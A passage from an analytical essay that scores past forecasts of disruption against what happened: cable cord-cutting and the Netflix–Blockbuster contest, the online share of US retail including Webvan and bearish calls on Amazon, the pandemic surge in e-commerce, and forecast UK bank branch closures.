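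The market researcher IMS Research forecast in 2011 that cable companies would lose 2.75 million subscribers between the end of 2010 and the end of 2015. By the Federal Communications Commission's counts, they lost nearly 7 million. Streaming had little to do with the error. Telephone companies gained about 6 million television customers in the same years, so most people leaving cable were buying the same bundle from another provider, as Forrester's *Marketers* pointed out in 2014.

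| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Death of cable" (headlines, 2005) | Subscriptions rose until 2012 | False alarm, at least eight years early |
| Evidence of cord-cutting "scant" (Moffett, 2010) | Total about level for three years | Right |
| Cable companies lose 2.75 million, 2010–2015 (IMS Research, 2011) | Nearly 7 million | 0.4 |
| Under 1% of subscribers cut the cord in 2013 (Deloitte) | Net loss of 0.1% | Probably right |
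| "A trickle" (Moffett, December 2013) | Traditional losses of over 6 million a year by 2020 | Right, then badly out of date |
| About 97 million traditional subscribers left in 2019 (eMarketer, 2015) | About 84 million | 1.15 |
| 6.2 million lost in 2020, including virtual bundles (UBS, 2019) | 4.3 million in the year to September | 1.4 |
| Losses of 6–7% a year in the medium term, which leaves about 61 million in early 2026 (UBS, 2019) | 62.2 million | 0.98 |

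The consulting firm Deloitte made its forecast in *The reality of "cord cutting" in North America* (2013). The forecast is scored here against a fall from 100.9 million subscribers to 100.8 million, cited by Vanderhoef and Sanson (2018). The score is only probable because new sign-ups can offset many cancellations in a net figure.

The eMarketer forecast was less accurate than the table suggests. In *Will You Pay For 'TV' in 2018?*, Roberts (2015) reported that eMarketer expected the number of subscribing households to fall below 100 million in 2016 and then drop by about a million a year. That implies a loss of roughly 4 million from the peak by 2019, less than a quarter of the actual loss of about 17 million. Almost any forecast looks accurate when it is scored on the customers who remain, because most customers stay in any given year. Even one year ahead, eMarketer expected only half of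 the 6.6 million household departures in 2020 (Fortune, 2020), though it could hardly have foreseen the pandemic.

John Hodulik, a securities analyst at the bank UBS, made the best forecast. In November 2019, he expected the industry to keep losing 6 to 7 percent of its subscribers a year, according to Techdirt's *Cable Execs Now Falsely Claiming Cord Cutting Is Slowing Down* (2019). The percentages imply that UBS started from about 92.5 million subscribers, which must include virtual bundles, since eMarketer had only 84 million traditional subscribers. Losing 6.5 percent a year from the end of 2019 would leave 61 million by spring 2026, close to the 62.2 million counted in early 2026 by MoffettNathanson, the research firm Moffett co-founded.

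Hodulik gave no end date for the "medium term", and the two firms may count a little differently. Still, the forecast was very accurate for one looking six years ahead, and more accurate than UBS's own forecast for the next twelve months. S&P Global's *Virtual multichannel services lift third quarter while traditional US multichannel decline slows* (2020) estimated that subscriptions fell by 4.3 million in the year to September 2020. Hodulik had simply assumed that the 2019 rate would last.

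### The reasons that failed

Moffett's main reason for doubting cord-cutting was the weak housing market. That reason was the first to fail, because housing recovered but subscribers did not come back. Next TV's *Cord Cutting No Longer an 'Urban Myth'* quotes what Moffett wrote in August 2013: "Cord cutting used to be an urban myth. It isn't anymore." The industry had lost 316,000 customers, about 0.3 percent, in twelve months (TVWeek's *Cord Cutting Is No Longer an Urban Myth* (2013)).

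That December, Moffett complained that the technology press wanted a story about overthrowing cable companies, and said cord-cutting was "not a torrent. It is a trickle." This was a fair description, since cord-cutting was running at 0.3 percent a year. But the reasons for expecting it to stay a trickle were weaker. According to MediaPost's *Parsing The Media Prognosticators*, Moffett and Bruce Leichtman, another industry analyst, thought young people wanted cable and were waiting until they could afford it. Moffett's evidence included a 27-year-old daughter who thought having cable was a sign of being rich. Two years later, Roberts wrote that industry insiders had once assured themselves that young people would subscribe when they settled down, but that it was now clear millennials saw no reason to pay for television at all.

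They also argued that the bundle was hard to break because channel owners didn't want to sell their channels separately. This held for years. Deloitte likewise counted on sports, news, reality shows and new drama and comedy staying mostly inside pay TV. But that depended on the channel owners, who could change their minds. They first sold old programs to Netflix, a habit that Moffett compared to crack in the same 2013 discussion. By the end of 2019 Disney had its own streaming service, and in August 2025 it began selling all of ESPN online without a bundle.

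Price held up best as a reason subscribers would leave. Moffett wrote in 2010 that pay TV could become unaffordable, and Jerry Kent, the chief executive of the cable company Suddenlink, warned other executives of a "tipping point" at which some customers could no longer pay (TV Tech's *Cable Show Roundup*). Moffett tied the problem to the business cycle, but prices kept rising after the economy recovered, while Netflix cost about $10 a month.

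Television executives remained skeptical of cord-cutting longer than the analysts did. In July 2015, executives at a conference in Aspen agreed that people were exaggerating the threat. Amy Banse of Comcast Ventures said that the volume of press coverage "doesn't quite match reality", and George Kliavkoff of Hearst Ventures joked that the killer app was television (Gallagher, 2015, *Why cord-cutting is a myth*). Within three weeks, Disney admitted that ESPN was losing subscribers, and six big media companies lost more than $45 billion of market value in a week, according to Fortune (2016).

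The most quoted remark came from Jeff Bewkes, chief executive of Time Warner, which owned HBO, CNN and the Warner Bros. studio. In December 2010 he told the New York Times that worrying about Netflix was like asking whether the Albanian army would take over the world. His reasoning was sensible, because Netflix depended on cheap licenses that studios had sold before they understood what streaming was worth, and they would charge far more next time. The studios did raise their prices, but Netflix started making its own programs. It grew from about 20 million subscribers to more than 300 million by the end of 2024. A year later it agreed to buy Warner Bros., but Paramount outbid it. Zaslav's company, which had taken over Time Warner's old channels, wrote down the value of its networks by $9.1 billion in 2024.

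### What Moffett and Charter said later

Moffett's later forecasts also erred in both directions. Losses eased for a while before Apple launched its streaming service in 2019, and he decided that the consensus view of a rapid collapse had been "too bearish" (Next TV's *Moffett*). VideoNuze's *Moffett* describes a later interview in which he said that traditional services' normal rate of decline was now probably 5 percent a year. He also gave up the theory that virtual bundles were drawing people away from cable, because many were leaving live television altogether. The rate of decline then more than doubled, to 12.3 percent in early 2024 (VideoNuze's *Amid Another Worst Quarter Ever for U.S. Pay TV*).

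In 2025 Moffett wondered whether the industry had "maybe, just maybe" stopped shrinking, with only sports and news fans left. According to Winslow in *Analyst*, total subscriptions rose by 303,000 that autumn, their first gain in eight years, but mostly because the football season had started. *The MVPD Winners Of 2026* (Jacobson, 2026) reports a gain nearly as large in the third quarter of 2026, but subscriptions are still falling year over year.

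Two chief executives of Charter, one of the largest cable companies, also seem to have misjudged how fast subscribers would leave. In 2019 Tom Rutledge said that the decline would slow because people with big televisions want live sports and news. Instead, it sped up for about five years. In August 2026 his successor, Chris Winfrey, said that losses would keep accelerating (NewscastStudio's *Executives predict TV's future, deals may decide otherwise* (2026)). But the traditional companies' decline had been slowing since late 2024, and Charter lost only 77,000 video customers in the next quarter. Winfrey's forecast covers three years, so it may yet come true. Still, the two forecasts are a reason to be wary of trusting an incumbent's sense of its own customers.

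### What did "50 million" mean?

In October 2020 CNBC reported that at least three unnamed major media companies expected pay TV subscriptions "to stabilize around 50 million". In early 2026 MoffettNathanson counted 40.9 million traditional subscriptions and 21.3 million virtual ones. Subscriptions have therefore fallen below the forecast level if the companies meant only traditional ones, but not if they meant both kinds.

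It is unclear whether CNBC's phrase refers to traditional subscribers. Techdirt's *Cable TV Execs Move Past Denial Stage* took it that way. Axios' *Pay-TV's death spiral* (2020) did too, but it mistakenly reported that the companies expected to lose 50 million subscribers, when they expected to have 50 million left.

The figures in the original report are more helpful. It forecast that 25 million households would leave over the next five years, on top of the 25 million that had left since 2012. Traditional pay TV peaked at 101 million in 2012, so losing 50 million would leave 51 million. As another check, the Leichtman firm's counts for the largest cable, satellite and telephone companies, given in Digital TV News' *Subscribers at major U.S. pay TV providers down 120,000 in 3Q 2020* (2020), add up to 74.9 million, and subtracting 25 million leaves 49.9 million.

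| What counts as a subscription | Autumn 2020 | After losing 25 million | Latest count | Ratio error of the 50 million forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional only | 74.9 million | 49.9 million | 40.9 million | 1.22 |
| Traditional and virtual | about 89 million | about 64 million | 62.2 million | 0.80 |

The 89 million, which follows from S&P Global's figures for the same quarter, can't produce a floor of 50 million, so the companies almost certainly meant traditional subscriptions. One reason for doubt is that channel owners also collect fees from virtual bundles, so a company forecasting its own revenue would have cared about the total. The heads of Fox and Viacom had said publicly that they were relying on these bundles to make up for losses (MediaPost's *TV Executives Tout OTT Bundles As Pay TV Subscribers Erode*). But the numbers fit traditional subscriptions closely, and that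 is better evidence than a guess about what the companies should have been counting.

The forecast failed because traditional subscriptions fell below 50 million around mid-2024, more than a year earlier than predicted, and kept falling by more than 10% a year. Under the other reading, the forecast would be off by about as much in the opposite direction, though its defenders could still argue that subscriptions might not fall below the floor.

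Disney would get a third answer from its own accounts. ESPN reached 54 million homes in November 2026, down from 61 million a year earlier (Keys, 2026, *Cord-cutting continues to erode ESPN's subscriber base*). The forecast's ratio error is therefore 0.93, but another year of similar losses would take ESPN below 50 million homes.

Surveying viewers doesn't clear up the definitions either. In a February 2026 survey reported in S&P Global's *Cutting the traditional TV cord* (2026), 47 percent of people without traditional pay TV said they had a virtual bundle, while MoffettNathanson's counts imply about 22 percent. Some respondents may have confused YouTube TV, a paid service, with YouTube.

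The forecast of lost revenue was much less accurate than the forecast of lost subscribers. CNBC forecast that the largest media companies would lose about $25 billion in subscription revenue, plus advertising. But in 2024 cable channels collected about $38.7 billion in fees from operators, only 3 percent less than the year before, according to S&P estimates in Fortune (2025). Even if fees had fallen that fast every year since 2020, the total drop in annual fees would have been about $5 billion. The average channel lost 7.1 percent of its homes in 2024, so channel owners made up more than half of the loss by charging more for each remaining home.

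### Why operators suffered less than channel owners

A hypothetical household pays its cable company $100 a month for television and $60 for internet service. The company passes $65 of the $100 on to channel owners and spends another $20 on equipment and service calls. If the household cancels television, the company loses $100 of revenue but only $15 of profit, which it can recover by raising the price of internet service. The channel owners lose $65 and some advertising revenue. They save almost nothing, because a football game costs the same to produce for 60 million homes as for 61 million.

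Moffett predicted around the start of 2019 that cable operators would withdraw from television to concentrate on broadband, without hurting their profits (Business Insider's *'No longer a compelling proposition'*). S&P Global reports that two smaller operators, Cable One and WOW, are leaving the video business, and that Cable One's cash flow has improved.

Satellite companies are a useful test of this explanation, because they sold the same channels but had no good broadband service to fall back on. AT&T bought the largest, DirecTV, in July 2015, the month of the Aspen conference, for about $67 billion including debt. In 2021 it spun off its American television business in a deal that valued the business at about $16 billion. AT&T had collected six years of profits in between, so the fourfold drop in value overstates its error, but it would not have paid $67 billion for a business it expected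 to shrink this fast.

Channel owners have had steadier losses. The fees Paramount collects from operators and subscribers for its television channels fell 5.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and their combined audience fell 15.5 percent, according to S&P Global (2026). Channel owners with popular sports have done better. Disney's sports revenue rose 16 percent in its latest quarter, even though ESPN has lost nearly half its homes since 2011.

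Broadband no longer protects the cable companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Charter lost 233,000 internet customers, three times as many as it lost in video (Manfredi, 2026, *Charter Communications Eyes $2 Billion in Cost Savings in 'Fundamental Redesign'*). It also wrote down its franchises by $6.33 billion (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Charter Communications Q3 2026*). Comcast lost 144,000 broadband subscribers to fiber networks and wireless home internet (Keith, 2026, *Comcast Loses 144,000 Broadband Subscribers in Third Quarter*). Moffett's advice was good for several years, but like Kodak's plan to rely on printer ink for income, it depended on a second business that also had competitors.

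### Blockbuster

Blockbuster, the largest American video rental chain, had nothing like broadband to sell to customers who stopped renting. Customers could also leave more easily because Blockbuster had no exclusive programs. American law lets anyone who buys a DVD rent it out, so Netflix, which began by mailing discs, could offer the same films without the studios' permission.

In 2000 Netflix's founders offered to sell their company to Blockbuster for $50 million, and Blockbuster declined. Netflix co-founder Marc Randolph recalls in *That Will Never Work* (2019) that Blockbuster's chief executive, John Antioco, seemed to be trying not to laugh, though Randolph was writing nearly twenty years later, after Netflix had won. Declining was not obviously foolish, because Netflix had about 300,000 subscribers and was losing a lot of money, and internet companies were failing every week. That same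 year Blockbuster signed a twenty-year agreement with Enron to deliver films over the internet, but it collapsed within months. Like Kodak and Knight Ridder, Blockbuster had picked the right technology far too early.

Blockbuster's public statements were less perceptive. In 2002 a spokeswoman said online rental services were "serving a niche market" and that the company had seen no business model that would last. Netflix made its first yearly profit in 2003. Blockbuster started its own mail service in 2004 and dropped most late fees in 2005. Antioco later said each move cost about $200 million. From late 2006 Blockbuster let online customers exchange their discs in its shops for free, which worked well enough that Netflix lost subscribers for the first time in the second quarter of 2007.

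It was also expensive, and Blockbuster already owed about a billion dollars, mostly because of a special dividend it paid when it separated from its parent company, Viacom, in 2004. Antioco left in 2007 after a dispute with the board, where the investor Carl Icahn had won seats. The new chief executive, Jim Keyes, raised the price of the online service and put the money into the shops. In December 2008 Keyes told the Motley Fool, an investment website, that neither Netflix nor Redbox, which rented discs from vending machines, was "even on the radar screen in terms of competition". He was more worried about Walmart and Apple.

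Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in September 2010, twenty-one months later. The satellite company Dish bought what was left for about $320 million and tried to use the Blockbuster name for a streaming service. Dish closed the last company-owned Blockbuster shops in the United States in early 2014, when Netflix had more than twice as many American subscribers as Dish.

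## Retail: how much shopping would move online

Online shopping has taken a growing share of American retail sales in nearly every year since the 1990s, but nobody knows where it will stop. In the third quarter of 2026 its share was nearly 18%, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Around 2000, market researchers' five-year forecasts of online sales were often two or three times too high. Later, a prominent bond analyst expected Amazon to run short of cash within a year. Around 2015, one of the same research firms forecast too little growth in online sales.

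### Why early sales don't reveal the final share

The substitution curve for cameras assumes that the new technology ends up with the whole market. That makes little sense for shopping, because few people will ever order gasoline or a forgotten pint of milk from a website. A more general version of the curve has a ceiling, K:

share = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t₀)))

Here *b* sets the speed, as before, and *t₀* is the year when the share reaches half of its ceiling, K. While the share is far below the ceiling, the formula is very close to K exp(b(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. A high ceiling with a late midpoint then gives almost the same numbers as a low ceiling with an early one.

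The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) reports that 1.0 percent of retail sales were online at the end of 2000 and 2.6 percent at the end of 2005. A curve with a ceiling of 20 percent passes through both points if *b* is 0.209 and the midpoint falls at the end of 2014. A curve with a ceiling of 60 percent also passes through both if *b* is 0.197 and the midpoint falls in mid-2021.

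| Fourth quarter | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 60% | Census share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2002 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2005 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| 2015 | 10.9% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| 2025 | 18.1% | 41.9% | 16.7% |

Both curves fit the first five years about as well as rounded data allow. The ceiling, K, affects them only by slowing the growth rate, which at any moment equals *b*(1 − share/K). At the end of 2005 that rate was 18.2 percent a year with the lower ceiling and 18.8 percent with the higher one. Both curves correctly predicted a share of 3.1 percent at the end of 2006.

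By 2010 both forecasts were too high, mostly because the online share of retail sales had stayed at 3.6 percent throughout 2008, during the recession. Someone who fitted a curve that winter could easily have concluded that the share would level off at about 4 percent, because a temporary slowdown looks the same as a lasting one while it is happening.

### Forecasts from the dot-com years

Forecasters had a recent reason to predict high online sales. In November 1998 the research firm Jupiter Communications predicted that online holiday sales would top $2.3 billion, and sales beat the forecast, according to Business 2.0. "Nobody believed any of this before holiday '98," said Seema Williams, an analyst at Forrester.

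Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*, published in 1999, forecast that 49 million households would shop online in 2004. Each would spend $3,738 a year, up from $1,167 in 1999, as they moved from occasional purchases to routine ones like groceries. If the number of households was about right, the Census total for 2004 works out to roughly $1,400 each, and most of the error was in how much people bought, as it was with Damodaran's forecast for Uber.

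Other firms' forecasts were higher. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that Giga Information Group expected $233 billion in 2004. Forrester's *The Web and Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion in Sales*, published while online shops were "dropping like flies", raised the firm's estimate for 2000 by 16 percent and forecast $269 billion for 2005. The outcomes below are sums of the quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026).

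| Forecast of US online sales | Census total | Ratio error | Year sales reached the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $108 billion in 2003, with travel (Forrester, 1998) | $56 billion | 1.9 | 2006 |
| $184 billion in 2004 (Forrester, 1999) | $70 billion | 2.6 | 2011 |
| $233 billion in 2004 (Giga, 2000) | $70 billion | 3.3 | 2013 |
| $269 billion in 2005 (Forrester, 2000) | $89 billion | 3.0 | 2014 |
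| $230 billion in 2008 (Forrester, 2003) | $138 billion | 1.7 | 2013 |
| $316 billion in 2010 (Forrester, 2004) | $167 billion | 1.9 | 2015 |
| $480 billion in 2019 (Forrester, 2015) | $554 billion | 0.87 | 2018 |

These scores are somewhat unfair to Forrester, because the Census Bureau's figures exclude online travel and ticket agencies (U.S. Census Bureau, *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026*, 2026), while the 1998 forecast included travel (InternetNews, *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*). Forrester later put online sales in 2003 at $95.7 billion, apparently with travel, which would reduce the ratio error from 1.9 to 1.1. It also expected online sales to more than double from their 2004 level to $316 billion, so its own figure for 2004 must have been below $158 billion, and its $184 billion forecast was at least 1.2 times that figure. Because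 Forrester both forecast the market and measured it, the firm had some influence over its own score.

Forecasts of the online share are even harder to compare. Forrester expected online sales of $230 billion in 2008, or 10 percent of retail sales, which implies total retail sales of $2.3 trillion. The Census Bureau's total, which includes cars and gasoline, was about $3.8 trillion. Forrester's dollar forecast was 1.7 times actual online sales. Comparing its 10 percent share with the actual 3.6 percent overstates the error, at 2.8 times, because the two shares are based on different totals.

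Differences in definition don't explain every forecasting error. In July 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *Keyboard nation* reported a prediction that a quarter of all shopping could be online by 2010. The share in 2010 was about 4.5 percent, and it still hasn't reached a quarter.

Differing definitions don't explain the forecast error in the last row of the table either, because Forrester's starting figure was close to the Census total. APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester* gives the firm's figure as $334 billion, and the Census total for 2015 was $331 billion. Forrester expected sales to grow about 9.5 percent a year from there, but they grew almost 14 percent a year. The forecast was slightly too low, after more than a decade in which the firm's forecasts had been too high.

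### Groceries and Webvan

The worst forecasts were for groceries. In January 1998, Andersen Consulting (now Accenture) predicted that 15 million to 20 million households would regularly order groceries and related goods from home by 2007, and that the business could be worth $85 billion a year. Fewer than 200,000 households did so at the time, according to *Study Predicts Boom in Online Grocery Shopping* (Nicholls, 1998). The firm also gave a range of $60 billion to $85 billion, or 8 to 12 percent of the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brands Tend to Carry More Weight Online*.

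The researchers worked on the study for two years with a consortium of 31 organizations, including incumbent supermarket chains. Orgel (1998) reported in a trade paper that they sorted shoppers into six groups by attitude, from people who disliked grocery shopping to people who enjoyed it and avoided technology. They found that households that ordered from home moved two thirds of their grocery spending to the new service. A Procter & Gamble manager expected the business to mature in eight to ten years, as warehouse clubs had. But the early users were the people keenest on the idea, so their habits were a poor guide to what the next 15 million households would do.

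Progressive Grocer's *Online Food & Bev Sales Expected Up 17 Percent in '06* reported that online food and beverage sales were expected to reach $6.2 billion in 2006. The magazine's *Online Sales of Food/beverage/grocery Down* later reported that they fell 8 percent that year, to about $4.9 billion, while every other major category grew. If 2007 sales were similar, Andersen's forecast was about seventeen times too high. *The Online Grocery Opportunity* cites an estimate that Americans spent $15 billion online in 2010 on packaged goods of all kinds, including soap. Andersen's forecast was nearly six times even this later and broader figure.

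Other researchers made similar mistakes. eMarketer forecast $33.6 billion of online grocery sales by 2002 and presented this as a correction to other firms' much higher forecasts, according to InternetNews' *eMarketer*. Jupiter's estimate for 2004, quoted in the magazine Choices, was $2.4 billion, or 0.4 percent of the grocery market. Forrester made a much better forecast, reported in InternetNews' *Online Grocery Sales $10.8 Billion in 2003*, that full-service online grocers would sell only $4.5 billion in 2003, less than 1 percent of the industry's total. But by 2000 Forrester expected online sales of groceries and household goods to reach $27.1 billion in 2004, with a fifth of all households as customers, Supermarket News reported.

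Webvan, an online grocer, bet more than a billion dollars on this kind of forecast. Louis Borders, co-founder of the Borders bookshops, conceived the company, and its backers included Benchmark Capital and the newspaper chain Knight Ridder. Webvan made its first deliveries around San Francisco on June 2, 1999. Five weeks later it ordered automated warehouses for 26 markets, at a cost of about $1 billion over two years, according to CNNfn's *Webvan in $1B expansion* (1999). Bechtel (1999), the warehouses' builder, announced that each one could handle as much volume as about 20 supermarkets.

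An order like that implies a forecast of demand. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco* reports that Borders planned to sell $300 million of groceries a year from the first warehouse, in Oakland, and expected it to make a profit within six to twelve months. If all 26 new warehouses matched those sales, they would sell $7.8 billion a year, more than three times Jupiter's estimate for the whole country in 2004.

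The Oakland warehouse could fill 8,000 orders a day, and at Webvan's average order of $105 it needed nearly that many to reach the $300 million in annual sales that Borders had forecast. After five quarters it was getting 2,350 orders a day. Sales were running at about $92 million a year, so the forecast had a ratio error of 3.3. Supermarket News reported that Webvan said it needed 3,300 to 3,500 slightly larger orders a day to cover its operating costs. About half the people who tried the service never used it again, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

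Webvan could have learned most of this from its Oakland warehouse before building others. David Beirne of Benchmark later explained why it didn't wait: "in order to raise the money, we had to promise investors rapid growth." The plan was partly a sales pitch, but the company did spend the money, and it hired George Shaheen, the head of Andersen Consulting, as its chief executive. Webvan lost $453 million on sales of $178 million in 2000 and closed in July 2001.

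Tesco, an incumbent British supermarket chain, invested much less in online groceries. It began in 1996 with one shop, where staff picked online orders from the ordinary shelves, and it charged for delivery, so it would have lost very little if demand had been weak. People in the industry often complained that Tesco didn't understand the internet. By 2000 its online sales were running at $420 million a year, more than twice Webvan's, though still under 2 percent of Tesco's total revenue. The Andersen study had found that customers wanted to order from the supermarket they already used, which was probably the study's most useful result.

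### Why some goods moved online sooner

A supermarket typically keeps a cent or two of profit from each dollar of sales, or about $2 on a $105 order. Its customers do the picking and driving for free, but an online grocer has to pay for both. Food is also heavy for its price, it spoils, and people often want it the same day. At the Andersen study's presentation, an executive of Peapod, an early online grocer, said the tough part "isn't software, it's getting groceries to the person's door in good shape."

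Books are easy to sell online because every copy is the same, a parcel service can deliver them, and a warehouse can stock far more titles than any shop. For electronics, postage is small relative to the price, and buyers can compare products by specification. Clothes are cheap to post, but people want to try them on, so sellers have to handle a lot of returns. By the early 2020s, on most estimates, Americans bought at least half of their printed books and about half of their electronics online, compared with roughly a third of their clothes and a tenth of their groceries.

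Forecasters could be far too early even about categories well suited to the internet. Gartner, a market researcher, expected North Americans to spend $59.7 billion online on computers and electronics in 2004, according to InternetNews' *N. American Online Retailing to Hit $29.3B This Year*. In 2006, Americans were on course to spend $16.8 billion online on computer hardware and software. Even if other electronics had doubled that, which seems generous, Gartner's forecast for 2004 would have been 1.8 times the 2006 total.

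The maximum share of all retail sales that could move online is an average of the maximums for each category, weighted by spending. Books are a tiny part of spending, while food, cars and gasoline are a large part. Forecasters could therefore learn very little about the overall maximum from Amazon's early success in books.

### The case against Amazon

On May 31, 1999, the financial weekly Barron's published a cover story called "Amazon.bomb". Ritholtz (2019), in *Amazon.Bomb (May 31, 1999)*, reports that Amazon's shares had already fallen by nearly half from their April high, to $118.75, which valued the company at about $19 billion. Barron's argued that this was still far too much because Walmart would compete online, growth in book sales would slow, and Amazon was making its results look better by leaving out some costs. The Motley Fool, an investment website, replied that the first two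 points had been obvious for two years and that the third showed ignorance of accounting.

*Looking Back at a Bearish Call on Amazon* (Ritholtz, 2019), written by a fund manager, calls the timing of the Barron's article great because Amazon's shares then fell 95 percent. But the shares first rose from about $59 (the price in Barron's, adjusted for a two-for-one split that September) to a peak of $113 in December, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Anyone who bet against Amazon on the day of the article faced a loss of 90 percent six months later. The 95 percent fall is measured from the December peak to the 2001 low, and the fall from the article's price was nearer 90 percent.

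In 2007, Amazon's shares rose above their price at the article's publication, but they fell below it again in late 2008 and didn't pass it for good until early 2009. Barron's was therefore right about the valuation for most of the ten years after the article, but badly wrong over a longer period. Amazon's market value passed $2 trillion in 2024, about a hundred times the value Barron's had thought excessive. Much of Amazon's profit now comes from renting computing power to other businesses, which it didn't yet do in 1999 and which research into bookselling would not have revealed.

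Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, made a narrower forecast that is easier to score. In a June 2000 report, he called Amazon's credit "extremely weak and deteriorating", citing its debts, negative cash flow and poor management of working capital. The shares fell 19 percent in a day (Richtmyer, 2000, *Street eyes Amazon's credit*). In February, the rating agency Moody's had already given a new issue of Amazon's notes a "highly speculative" rating of Caa3 (Mutter, 2000, *Moody's Wary of New Amazon Offering*).

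Suria's attention to working capital made sense because customers pay an online shop at once, while the shop pays its suppliers weeks later. A fast-growing shop therefore holds cash that it will soon have to pay out. After Christmas, the bills come due and sales drop. If suppliers get nervous and ask for their money sooner, the cash can disappear quickly. Publishing a report like Suria's could itself make suppliers nervous, and so raise the chance that its forecast would come true.

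Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, answered that the company had "a billion dollars in cash" and expected its operations to bring in more over the rest of the year, according to E-Commerce Times' *Angry Bezos Blasts Analyst Report*. About $600 million of that billion must have come from the notes that Moody's disliked, which Amazon sold in February 2000, a month before technology shares peaked. If Amazon had waited until the summer to sell them, Suria might well have been right.

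Suria had expected trouble at Amazon in the first half of 2001, but as that half-year began, *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* (Suria, 2001) moved the likely date to "later on this year". The trouble never came, and Amazon made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001. *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001) reported that Amazon's operating loss, before some costs, had shrunk from 26 percent of sales in the last quarter of 1999 to 6 percent a year later, and to 2 percent in the United States. Webvan's loss for 2000 was two and a half times its sales. Amazon's losses were shrinking quickly as it grew, though both companies looked like internet shops that were burning through cash.

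### Forecasts that shops would close

In 2013 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen forecast that traditional retailers would go out of business and people would shop online. His argument, like the one about newspapers losing classified ads, rested on fixed costs. A chain of shops has to pay for rent and stock whether or not customers come, so it can fail long before most of them have left, as happened to some chains.

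Andreessen's forecast has held up poorly for retail as a whole. According to the Census Bureau, offline sales rose from about $4.1 trillion in 2013 to about $6.2 trillion in the year to September 2026, slightly faster than consumer prices. Online sales accounted for about a third of the growth in retail sales over that period. Andreessen gave no deadline, so his defenders can still say it is too early to judge.

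Analysts at Credit Suisse made a more specific forecast in 2017, that a sizable minority of American malls would close by 2022. The forecast is hard to score because there is no official count of malls, and private counts for 2022 differ by hundreds. A mall can also lose its department stores and half its tenants and still be open. The pandemic shut nearly every mall for weeks during the forecast period, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't show that the analysts had judged online shopping correctly.

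### The pandemic jump

When American shops shut in the spring of 2020, the online share of retail sales rose from 11.9 percent to 16.3 percent in one quarter. Executives and consultants soon claimed that the pandemic had pulled forward years of growth. The number of years depended on which earlier growth rate they used for comparison. ITIF's *E-Commerce Leapt From 10.5 Percent of Retail Sales to 14.6 Percent* (2022) found that the share grew by 0.49 points a year from 1998 to 2019 and by 4.1 points in 2020, which is more than eight years' growth at the earlier rate. But growth had been speeding up, and at the rate of the five years before the pandemic, 0.92 points a year, the 2020 rise was equal to about four and a half years' growth. ITIF, a Washington think tank, added that the jump was probably temporary.

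Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, hired heavily because it expected the pandemic surge in online shopping to last. In July 2022 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees he had bet that the pandemic would permanently advance the online share of retail spending by five or even ten years' growth. He said the bet had failed and the company would cut about a tenth of its staff.

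A simple test is to draw a straight line through the shares at the ends of 2014 and 2019 and extend it.

| Quarter | Census share | Pre-pandemic line | Years ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | 16.3% | 11.7% | 5.0 |
| Q2 2021 | 14.6% | 12.6% | 2.2 |
| Q2 2022 | 14.2% | 13.5% | 0.8 |
| Q2 2024 | 16.1% | 15.3% | 0.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 16.9% | 17.0% | −0.1 |

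The online share of shopping did rise by five years' worth of growth in one quarter, but it lost most of its lead over the earlier trend within two years and all of it by 2025. Lütke's bet looks better in dollar sales, of which Shopify earns a cut. Online sales in 2022 were $972 billion, about 19 percent above their earlier trend, because prices had risen and Americans were spending more on goods of every kind.

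The line was accurate partly by luck. A line through the previous ten years instead of five would have given 15.6 percent for early 2026, and extending the percentage growth rate of the same five years would have given nearly 22 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau has since revised its figures, raising several recent quarters in September 2026. Its latest unadjusted share is 17.2 percent for the third quarter, compared with 16.5 percent a year before.

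An S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the steady growth since 2014 is weak evidence of where the ceiling is. If the midpoint came around 2020, when the underlying share was about 12 percent, the ceiling is about 24 percent. If the midpoint is now, the ceiling is about 35 percent. If growth speeds up again, the ceiling is higher still.

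## Banks, universities and printed books: disruptions forecast too early or too large

Between 2010 and 2015, prominent people forecast that banks would lose up to half of their branches and staff, that half of American colleges would go bankrupt, and that e-books would outsell printed books. British banks closed branches even faster than forecast, but their staff numbers held up. Most colleges are still open, and print still earns several times as much as e-books.

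### Banks

Antony Jenkins, who ran Barclays, one of Britain's largest banks, until July 2015, said in a speech that November that financial services were approaching an "Uber moment". He forecast that the number of branches and employees "may decline by as much as 50 percent over the next 10 years", and by at least 20 percent in a milder scenario, according to East & Partners' *Banks will half staff number in next decade* (2015). He also expected "massive pressure on incumbent banks", which would struggle to earn the profits shareholders wanted, according to Business Insider's *Ex-Barclays boss*.

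Jenkins was right about branches. The consumer group Which? counted 9,803 in Britain in January 2015, according to Credit Connect's *Over a third of bank branches closed in five years* (2019). Wilson reports for Which? in *Bank branch closures* that banks and building societies had closed 6,872 by August 2026, or 69 percent of the network. About two thirds had closed by the end of 2025, excluding the 214 closed in 2026, so even Jenkins's harsher scenario was too mild. The official count covers many more branches and shows a slower decline, from 10,410 in 2019 to 6,870 in 2024, according to City AM's *UK banks carry out sweeping branch closures as customers go digital* (2025).

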